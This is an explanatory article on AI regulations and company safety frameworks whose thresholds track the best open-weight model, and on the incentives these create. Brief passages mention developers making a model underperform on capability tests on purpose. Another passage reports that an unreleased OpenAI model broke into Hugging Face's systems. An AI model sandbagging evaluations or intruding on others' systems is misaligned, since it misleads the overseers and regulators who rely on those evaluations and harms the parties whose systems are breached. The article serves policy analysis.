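# AI rules whose threshold follows the best open-weight model, and the incentives they create

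## What it means to tie a threshold to the best open model

An open-indexed threshold is a cut-off in an AI rule that exempts every model weaker than the best model the public can download. It can appear in a statute, an export regulation or a company's own safety policy. The rule sets no fixed number, so the cut-off rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model, and some models that were covered the day before become exempt without having changed. Supporters see little point in guarding a capability that anyone can already get for free. But the firms under the rule also decide what to publish and when, so they can move the cut-off themselves.

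### Weights and publication

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good. Anyone with the trained weights can run the model, given enough hardware and a few extras. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and code that runs the model on any input.

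An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a *closed-weight model* keeps the weights private and offers access through its own service, or offers no access.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI models by how much access outsiders have. Nobody outside the firm can use the most restricted models. Next come models offered through chat applications and programming interfaces, and then services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without holding it. All of these count as closed. A model becomes open-weight when outsiders can download its weights. A developer can also share the training data and training code, which brings the release closer to "open source" in the strict sense, but few do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined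 sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. This makes no difference for a threshold, because the weights are enough to let anyone who downloads them use the model's capabilities.

A firm that hosts its model can refuse a request, watch for patterns of abuse, close an account, repair a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a firm can open a closed model later but cannot then close it again. They do not oppose open release, and Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes weights itself. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down their copies, which stops many casual users,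 but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated user can still get the files because other people will have stored them or put them up elsewhere. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it. A malicious user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, then pass the altered copy on.

The *open frontier* is the capability of the best open-weight model at a given date, and the *overall frontier* is the capability of the best model of any kind. Because the release of model weights is final, the open frontier can rise but cannot fall. A legislature can lower a fixed threshold that it has set too high, but if a threshold tied to the open frontier rises too high, its only remedy is to rewrite the rule.

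### Four ways to draw the line

The duties involved take money and time. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, report incidents, pay for *weight security* (measures against theft or leakage of the weights) and build *deployment safeguards* (refusals, filters, account checks and other limits on what users can do with the model). Some of these duties come from law, and others from a developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on which safeguards it applies at which level of dangerous capability.

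Hardly anyone wants such duties to apply to every model, so the rules have to define which models they cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule without a way to tell whether it covers a given product. A vague definition leads some firms to do too much and others too little. Even a clear definition can be wrong. Maldonado’s *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes two errors: covering too much, which burdens harmless models, and covering too little, which exempts risky ones.

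Most existing laws set a fixed threshold of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that this measure is practical because a developer usually knows the figure before training starts and outsiders can check it fairly easily. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. At the same time, growing budgets push more models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of models above 10²⁶ operations at 2 in April 2025 and forecast between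 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

A threshold can also be set at a fixed level of capability. SB 1047, a California bill, is an unusually clear example. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The standard would have stayed at 2024 performance however cheap training became. (Later amendments dropped this test, and the governor vetoed the bill.) But capability is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler note that developers can run the tests only during or after training, that experts disagree about which tests are adequate, and that a firm can make its model underperform on purpose.

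Both of these are *fixed thresholds*, which change only when someone amends the rule. A threshold may instead follow the overall frontier. It could be set at the compute of the largest model to date, or at a tenth of that. The number of models above such a threshold stays fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, from 2025 to 2028. The EU's law partly takes this approach. Besides its fixed figure, it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as a moving standard.

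An open-indexed threshold moves with the most capable open-weight model. A US export rule of January 2025 contained one. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule excluded closed-weight models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The case for this design rests on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with a stated *baseline*, such as the internet without any AI or the models already in circulation. If the baseline includes a strong model that anyone can download, a weaker closed model would seem to add little risk.

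At least one model, the best one, always meets a threshold set at the overall frontier. If the threshold instead follows the best open-weight model, and that model is also the best in the world, every weaker closed model is exempt and the rule may cover nothing.

### The rule and a worked example

Let F be the capability of the best open-weight model on a given day. A developer owes the duty for a closed-weight model if the model's capability is at least F, and owes nothing if it is lower.

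"At or above" means that the duty still applies to a closed model exactly level with the best open one. The rule has to be limited to closed models, because the open model that sets F is always level with F and would otherwise always be covered. Such a rule also differs from one that simply exempts open-weight models, like the plan for voluntary government reviews that Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Under that kind of exemption, the duties on closed models stay the same whatever open models other people publish.

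Suppose three closed models, A, B and C, score 90, 70 and 50 on an agreed test, and the only open model scores 60, so F is 60. Then a developer publishes a new open model that scores 75.

| Closed model | Score | Duty when F = 60 | Duty when F = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 70 | Yes | No |
| C | 50 | No | No |

Only B is released from the duty, though its weights and users are the same as before. Its developer may now stop paying for weight security or remove deployment safeguards, whichever the duty required. The duty still applies to A, but A's margin has shrunk from 30 points to 15, and an open release at 91 would free A as well.

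The rule works the same way whether a university, a foreign rival, or B's own developer published the 75-point model. If B's developer published it at least partly to free B from the duty, that is a *threshold-lifting release*. If the developer instead expects someone else to publish a 75-point model in June, it can avoid the duty by delaying B's launch from May to July.

That second option depends on guesswork, because under an open-indexed threshold a developer can estimate its own model's strength but not where F will be when the model is ready. A fixed compute threshold would let the developer work out before training whether the duty will apply.

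How long the duty lasts depends on the *open lag*, the time it takes for a capability first seen in a closed-weight model to appear in an open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model on sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. A closed model had first reached 337 at the start of September, and Kimi's weights came out 64 days later, on 4 November. If an open-indexed threshold had used this index, a firm that launched a closed model scoring just under 337 at the start of September would have owed its duties for about nine weeks. The true lag is probably longer, since a closed model may reach a score in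 private before it goes on sale.

### What counts towards F

A drafter has to settle several details of F's definition before anyone can calculate it, and those choices change the threshold substantially.

A threshold tied to the best open model depends on how models are measured. The US export rule compared them by the number of training operations. That is easier to verify than capability, but a large, badly trained open model would raise the threshold further than its abilities justify. A test of general capability has a different weakness, because open models trail closed ones by more in some areas than in others. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. A threshold based on general capability could therefore release a closed model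 from its duties on hacking before any open model matched it at hacking. A separate threshold for each kind of danger would avoid this but would require more testing.

The threshold also depends on whose releases count. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, at 323. In early December, the threshold would have been there under a US rule that ignored foreign releases, 14 points lower than under a rule that counted Kimi.

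The most serious confusion is over the word "public". For F, a model is publicly released when people can download its weights, but writers also call a model "publicly available" when people can pay to use it but can't download it. Raschka does so when he compares open models with the best "publicly available" proprietary one, and Kumar and Manning count "publicly available models" without separating downloads from paid services. This is harmless in a chart or a forecast, but in a rule it would replace the open frontier with the best model on sale. On the December figures, the threshold would have been 368 instead of 337, and the duty would have applied only to Fable 5.2 and any unreleased models at least as strong. A firm could then exempt its older models by selling a better one, without publishing any weights. The argument from marginal risk would also be much weaker, because the owner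 of a hosted model can still filter it, monitor it and withdraw it.

Doubts about an open-indexed threshold raise three questions. Does it give firms a reason to release weights they would otherwise have kept private? Does it make it worthwhile for firms to delay a release until somebody else's open model comes out? If F keeps rising for several years, will the rule still cover anything important, or will models that were dangerous when it began have dropped out one after another?

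## Laws and official proposals that use the open frontier

The open frontier appears in an American export rule that no firm ever had to obey, in a European code that developers sign voluntarily, and in a recommendation that an American agency made in 2024. Each defines the open frontier differently and attaches different duties to it. A few other rules sound similar, but their thresholds follow something other than the best open-weight model.

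### The US export rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of sensitive products, each with a classification number, and exporting a listed product may require a licence. In January 2025 the bureau added 4E091, which covers the weights of the most advanced AI models. The entry was a small part of the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a long regulation, mostly about chips, that is usually called the AI Diffusion rule.

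The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The licence requirement applied to every country, but the bureau planned to approve applications for 18 listed close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It waived the licence for companies based in those places if they kept the weights under specified security measures. It planned to refuse applications for all other destinations. The rule also applied to foreign developers who trained their models on chips made with US technology. It did not restrict remote use, so customers abroad could still use a model through its developer's service.

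An exporter had to count the operations used in initial training and in everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean data. As an example, the bureau gave the formula 6ND for a basic network with N weights trained on D items of data. For each item, the network uses 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to work out how to correct the weights. By that formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion items, which for a language model are short pieces of text.

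The bureau also had a rule for models trained on text written by another model, as they often are. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data to the count. If the generating model's weights were private, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train it. A firm that trained on data from an open model therefore had a lower count than one that did so in the same way with a closed model.

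### How 4E091 used the best published model

Two notes at the end of the entry tied the control to open models. Note 1 excluded published weights. Export law treats software as published when the public can get it and is free to pass it on. The bureau explained that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now".

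Note 2 contained the open-indexed threshold. An exporter needed no licence for a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model from any country. To calculate the threshold, the exporter would identify that published model using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", then estimate how many operations it would take to reach the same level with the most efficient published training methods.

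The 10²⁶ floor still applied, so the threshold in practice was

threshold = the higher of 10²⁶ and M.

In January 2025 M was almost certainly below 10²⁶, because no known open model had used that many operations, even with its developer's own methods. The exclusion therefore exempted nobody at first, and would have begun to do so only once someone published an open model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to match.

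Suppose M has risen to 3 × 10²⁶. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is now exempt, but one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ is not. If another developer then publishes a model that would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the second closed model also becomes exempt.

Because M assumes efficient training, a large but badly trained open model would raise the threshold only as far as its benchmark scores warranted.

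The note's test for closed models was less careful, since it counted only training operations. In its preamble the bureau described the exempt models as "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the note could exempt a stronger one. With M at 3 × 10²⁶, a developer with secret training methods might use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to build a model that beats every open model, and that model would be exempt. The bureau knew that such methods existed, since it listed proprietary algorithms among the reasons closed models were ahead. Conversely, a wasteful developer could use 4 × 10²⁶ operations on a model weaker than the best open one and still need a licence.

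The last sentence of Note 2 let the threshold rise when somebody published a better model but did not let it fall when somebody found a better training method. M would normally fall between open releases, because better methods let a developer match any given model with fewer operations. The bureau ruled this out "to provide certainty", so an exporter whose model had become exempt could count on its staying exempt. However, a later developer could use the better methods to train a much stronger model with the same number of operations, and that model would be exempt too.

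### Open models that somebody trains further

A company can download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. Most of the closed model's ability may still come from the public weights. Note 1 exempted such models unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of M, whichever was higher.

This allowance also followed the open frontier. Since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is a quarter of 10²⁶, the company could always add up to a quarter of the threshold in force. With M at 3 × 10²⁶, that is 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Beyond the allowance, the exporter would have to judge the model like any other closed model, on a count that included the original training. (The bureau's preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵. That breaks the pattern and looks like a slip.)

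The 25 per cent is a share of M, the number of operations that efficient methods would need. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary of the rule, misreads it as a share of the operations that went into the most advanced open-weight model. If a developer spent 6 × 10²⁶ operations on an open model that others could match with 3 × 10²⁶, the allowance would be twice as large on the law firm's reading.

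Although the threshold moved with the market, exporters would have depended on officials to find out where it was. They could not easily have calculated M themselves, because they would have had to choose the benchmarks, combine the scores and estimate the resources needed for a training run that nobody had carried out. The bureau let them rely on its published guidance or on any technical opinions issued by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, an exporter could ask the bureau to classify the model.

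### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal and replace it. Nobody ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091 or work out M, so there is no record of how exporters or open-weight developers would have behaved.

The rule remained legally in effect after the May announcement, although people often describe the announcement as its end. A year later, GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completes a formal repeal. GAO also held that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. By then, Commerce had withdrawn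 a draft replacement in March without giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. On 7 August 2026, the regulations still included the exception that let trusted companies receive 4E091 weights without a licence (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*).

The repeal appears to have come in November. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter, reported on 2 December that the bureau had formally rescinded the Diffusion rule. Its details match those of an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), that rule restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips and added controls on remote access to them. Both accounts are mainly about chips, but a full repeal would also remove 4E091, the only legally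 binding threshold in American regulation that followed the best open-weight model.

### Commitment 6 of the EU Code of Practice

The European example is in use. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The *Code of Practice*, which the European Commission's AI Office published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they meet this duty and others in the Act. In Commitment 6, signatories promise to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level by protecting their models and the hardware that holds them.

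A one-sentence exemption frees a model from the commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights the public can download. As in the American rule, a closed model exactly level with the best open one is still covered, and it doesn't matter who published the open model or where. Unlike the American rule, the commitment compares capabilities directly, without converting them into operations, so a developer gets no advantage from unusually efficient methods.

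The outcome then depends on how a provider shows that its model is inferior, but the commitment contains no test for this. It specifies no benchmark or margin of error, and it assigns no office to rank open models. A provider has to make its own case and be ready to defend it to the AI Office.

Even the meaning of "inferior" is uncertain when neither model is better at everything. Suppose a closed model scores below the best open model overall but above it in biology. If only the overall score counts, the closed model is exempt. But the commitment uses the plural "capabilities" and requires at least one model that exceeds them, which could mean that a single open model has to be better at everything. The closed model would then still need protection. This second reading fits the purpose better, because a thief who wanted help with biology would gain something from the closed model that no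 open model could provide. It would also leave far fewer models exempt.

The commitment applies throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including training. A model that has only begun training can do very little, so on a literal reading it starts out exempt. The duty begins when its capabilities reach the open frontier, which may happen before anyone has tested for it. A cautious provider would secure the weights from the start of any run it expected to end above the open frontier.

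A signatory's security duty for a model lasts until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. There is little point in guarding weights that anyone can download. The duty also doesn't cover closed models weaker than the best open model, so a signatory that publishes a new best open model ends the duty both for that model and for every weaker closed model, including its own. Until publication, the signatory has to protect the model like any other, even if it always meant to release the weights.

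The exemption covers only security. Even when a stronger open model is available, a signatory still has to identify and analyse its own model's systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, put deployment safeguards in place, report to the AI Office and track serious incidents. Commitment 6 deals with stolen and leaked weights, so the exemption applies to the duty for which it matters most that anyone can download a better model.

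The Code's exemption for models weaker than an open one also has limited legal effect. Providers choose whether to sign the Code, and the AI Office warns that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Act's cybersecurity duty, in Article 55, contains no such exemption. A signatory that stops protecting an exempt model still complies with the Code, but the Commission could in principle find that its security fell short of what the Act requires. This seems unlikely while the AI Office stands by the exemption. A provider can reasonably rely on the exemption when planning, though it gives weaker protection than an exclusion written into the law.

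### The 2024 recommendation on audits

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the US Commerce Department, reported on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to encourage audits of certain closed-weight models, particularly those more capable than advanced open models, and to require audits where it has the authority.

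NTIA wanted to audit closed models stronger than the best open ones because they are a "leading indicator" of what open models will be able to do later. It did not make the usual argument for an open-indexed threshold, which is that weaker closed models are harmless because the public already has something better. The agency called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway", because restrictions on open weights work best before a capability reaches an open model. Officials can learn what to prepare for by auditing the closed models.

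This reasoning supports the comparison with open models even if one rejects the argument from marginal risk. Once open models overtake a closed one, auditors can no longer use it to predict what open models will do, and they can move on to a stronger closed model. But if an open model became the best in the world, officials would have no such model to learn from, and a new capability could reach the public without warning.

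The recommendation was also looser than a threshold. NTIA wrote "especially", which sets a priority for auditors without exempting weaker closed models. It did not propose a single benchmark score or a fixed amount of compute, and it warned that any numerical measure gradually goes out of date. It gave the example of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that beat Meta's earlier 70-billion-weight model on several benchmarks.

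In its report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. In the meantime, it wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights. Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the report when it exempted open weights from licence requirements and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

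### Rules that look similar

The AI Act also has a moving definition. Under Article 3, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. These include closed models, so the standard follows the overall frontier. On Raschka's figures for early December 2026, the Act's reference model would be Claude Fable 5.2, and Commitment 6's would be Kimi K3.1 Pro. Releasing an open model that trails the best closed model does not raise the Act's standard, so nobody can escape the Act's duties that way.

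On its own, the Act's definition would cover only the few most capable models, but its compute presumption, set at 10²⁵ operations, brings in many more. The Act first determines which models carry systemic risk, and Commitment 6 then exempts some of those from security duties because a stronger open model exists.

The Code contains another form of relief that people could confuse with Commitment 6. An appendix to its safety chapter lets a signatory do less, such as skipping evaluation by outside experts, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model would normally have been through the Code's full risk assessment, and the signatory has to know enough about it to make the comparison. It can be one of the signatory's own closed models. A stronger open release does not by itself make other models "similarly safe", because the comparison is with a model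 whose risks somebody has examined and accepted. The drafters gave criteria for this comparison, including benchmark scores and differences in design and safeguards, but did not say how to show inferiority under Commitment 6.

US President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 on the security risks of powerful models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the order lets the government get access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August, officials presented a framework for these reviews to executives from the leading companies. Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026) that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks and exempts American open-weight models. Developers submit their models voluntarily, though industry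 executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky.

As far as outsiders can tell, the threshold here follows the state of the art in one field, cybersecurity. Open models are exempt as a class, but they do not set the level at which closed models become exempt. They could do so if officials also counted open models when judging the state of the art, and an open model took the lead. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and the White House to disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. The sources thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

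The public cannot check the definition because the White House has kept the framework private. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the text, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that it still had not.

### Whether to review open models as well

American officials have exempted open models twice, in the Diffusion rule and in the review framework, and both times they seem to have kept the option of ending the exemption. In the Diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was "not today" imposing controls. Under the review framework, Xinhua reported, open-weight models exempt at first might face review later if their capabilities leapt forward. It is unknown what would count as such a leap, or whether the review would happen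 before the weights were released.

The EU already includes open models. The Code exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models carry systemic risk. Providers must assess an open model with systemic risk as they would any other model with systemic risk.

Much of the public argument in Washington has been about secrecy. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish its AI review framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers are exempt, but they cannot read the terms of the exemption, and officials could change its limits without telling them.

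Reviewing open models before release would mean that each one is checked before it can raise an open-indexed threshold for closed models. A threshold can rise without that check under the Diffusion rule as written, and under Commitment 6 if the open model is below the level of systemic risk.

| Rule | Index | Measure | Duty lifted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export classification 4E091 | Best published model | Operations needed to match it, with a floor of 10²⁶ | Export licence for weights | Never enforced; reportedly repealed |
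| EU Code, Commitment 6 | At least one stronger downloadable model | Capabilities, with no set test | Weight security | In use; voluntary |
| NTIA recommendation | Advanced open-weight models | Capabilities, with no set test | None; sets a priority for audits | Advice only |
| AI Act, high-impact capabilities | Most advanced models of any kind | Capabilities; presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic-risk duties | Binding law |
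| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" models | A reference model accepted as safe | Risk comparison, including benchmarks | Some evaluation duties | In use; voluntary |
| US pre-release review | State of the art in hacking | Benchmarks | Government testing before release | Voluntary; text unpublished when last reported |

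## Company safety frameworks that compare a model with its rivals

AI developers make similar comparisons in their own safety frameworks, mostly in looser terms than the export rule or the EU Code. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the London research group GovAI, counted thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025. It found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) state or imply that their precautions may depend on what competitors have released.

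Under Commitment 6 of the EU Code, the security duty ends automatically when a stronger open model exists. Most of the company clauses instead let the firm choose whether to do less, and in most of them a rival's closed model can count as well as an open one.

### The wording in October 2025

Anthropic's clause had the longest history. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards on these grounds,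 Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one at the Critical level opens up new routes. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI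 would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before the second version, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision. That provision allows it to adjust the security level it recommends for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security.

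Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, and each includes the comparison in its definition of a dangerous model. For Meta, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models". Amazon looks for help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Its framework doesn't mention other models, and Williams and colleagues include it only because "existing tools" might cover them.

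Anthropic and OpenAI compare a model with its rivals when choosing safeguards, while Meta makes the comparison when defining danger. If Anthropic or OpenAI used its clause, the model would still count as dangerous, and the company would have to decide openly to protect it less. Under Meta's definition, a model with a strong enough rival never counts as critical, so Meta has no such decision to announce. Taken literally, the definition also has the odd result that if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical, because the attack would still be possible with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and Meta may well not read it this way.

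OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by using a fixed baseline. It rates a model High if the model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release therefore can't change the model's rating, though it can affect the safeguards that OpenAI requires. Google DeepMind had a similar baseline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It measured the added harm against a world without generative AI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies.

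### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and removed the clause that GovAI had quoted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The old clause was an exception to that kind of promise. Anthropic no longer needs the exception because it now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the second list unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this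 has not happened yet.

Anthropic promises to keep or improve its present protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters on the model's answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security for the weights. The promise would still hold if someone released a stronger open-weight model. For more capable models, such as those that could automate AI research, Anthropic mostly promises to do specific work and report on it, without guaranteeing a level of safety.

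Anthropic also considers its rivals when deciding whether to go ahead. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it believes that the industry as a whole is creating high risk, and justifies continuing partly because its own share is small, the report must explain that reasoning, including how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how much the comparison influenced the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve the report. When this marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also approve it.

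An appendix to Anthropic's safety framework makes some of the company's commitments depend on whether its competitors have similar models and can show they are safe. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors also have such models and all of them can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary.

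A single open-weight model at that level would probably end both commitments to delay. Anthropic would no longer be the only developer at that level, and it could not easily conclude that every competitor had contained the risk once one of them had given up control of its model. A reckless closed-weight developer would have the same effect, so the threshold is not tied strictly to open-weight models.

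Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when neither commitment applies. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company went on to pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security could catch up with development. The policy allows such a pause but does not seem to require one when competitors are close behind.

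### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force, but it may not be for long. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, and another, Astra, came close to the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had written in that framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

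*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system, which checks a model's internal activity as it produces text, needs roughly 20 per cent more computing. Under its rewritten rules, OpenAI requires the system for much of the training of its most capable models. It has not suggested that it would drop the monitoring because of a rival, but this rare figure gives some idea of how much computing a company could save by relaxing a safeguard that uses a lot of it.

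In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It contains no clause about lowering safeguards because of rivals. It keeps the 2021 baseline for biology, and its security chapter does not exempt models weaker than an open one, although Commitment 6 would allow that exemption.

OpenAI's omission of the clause from the framework required by California's SB 53 may matter more than the clause itself. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a clause about rivals in that document would become part of a legal obligation. OpenAI has kept its clause in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. If a rival released a dangerous model, OpenAI could relax the safeguards in the voluntary framework, but it would still have to keep those it had promised under the SB 53 framework.

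### Triggers and conditions

The table gives the most recent wording discussed here, with Anthropic's old clause for comparison.

| Framework | What can set it off | What may change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced) | A rival at or near a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Security and deployment safeguards | Acknowledge overall risk; press for regulation |
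| Anthropic, July 2026 | High risk across the industry, of which Anthropic adds a small part | The decision to continue | Published reasoning; board and trust approve if it plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards for that danger | Confirmation; no meaningful added risk; public notice; stay more protective, with evidence |
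| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar "publicly available" models with weaker security | Weight security | None specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Anything else that would make the same catastrophe possible | Whether the model counts as critical | None specified |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | The model's danger rating | None specified |
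| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold | None specified |

Only Microsoft names open-weight models, though an open release could affect the outcome under any of these frameworks.

Google DeepMind's clause is the closest to Commitment 6 because it also concerns weight security, but it has the ambiguity about the word "public" described earlier. If the similar model is available only through its developer's website, a thief would still have to steal weights to get a copy of either model, and the other developer's poor security is a weak reason for Google DeepMind to lower its own.

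OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of those that apply to a specific safeguard. They are hard to meet when the rival model is closed. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer would have to establish how capable the rival model is, how well its owner protects it, and whether relaxing the developer's own safeguards would add to total risk. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and public test results may exaggerate a model's abilities. Even a company's own models can be hard to judge. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

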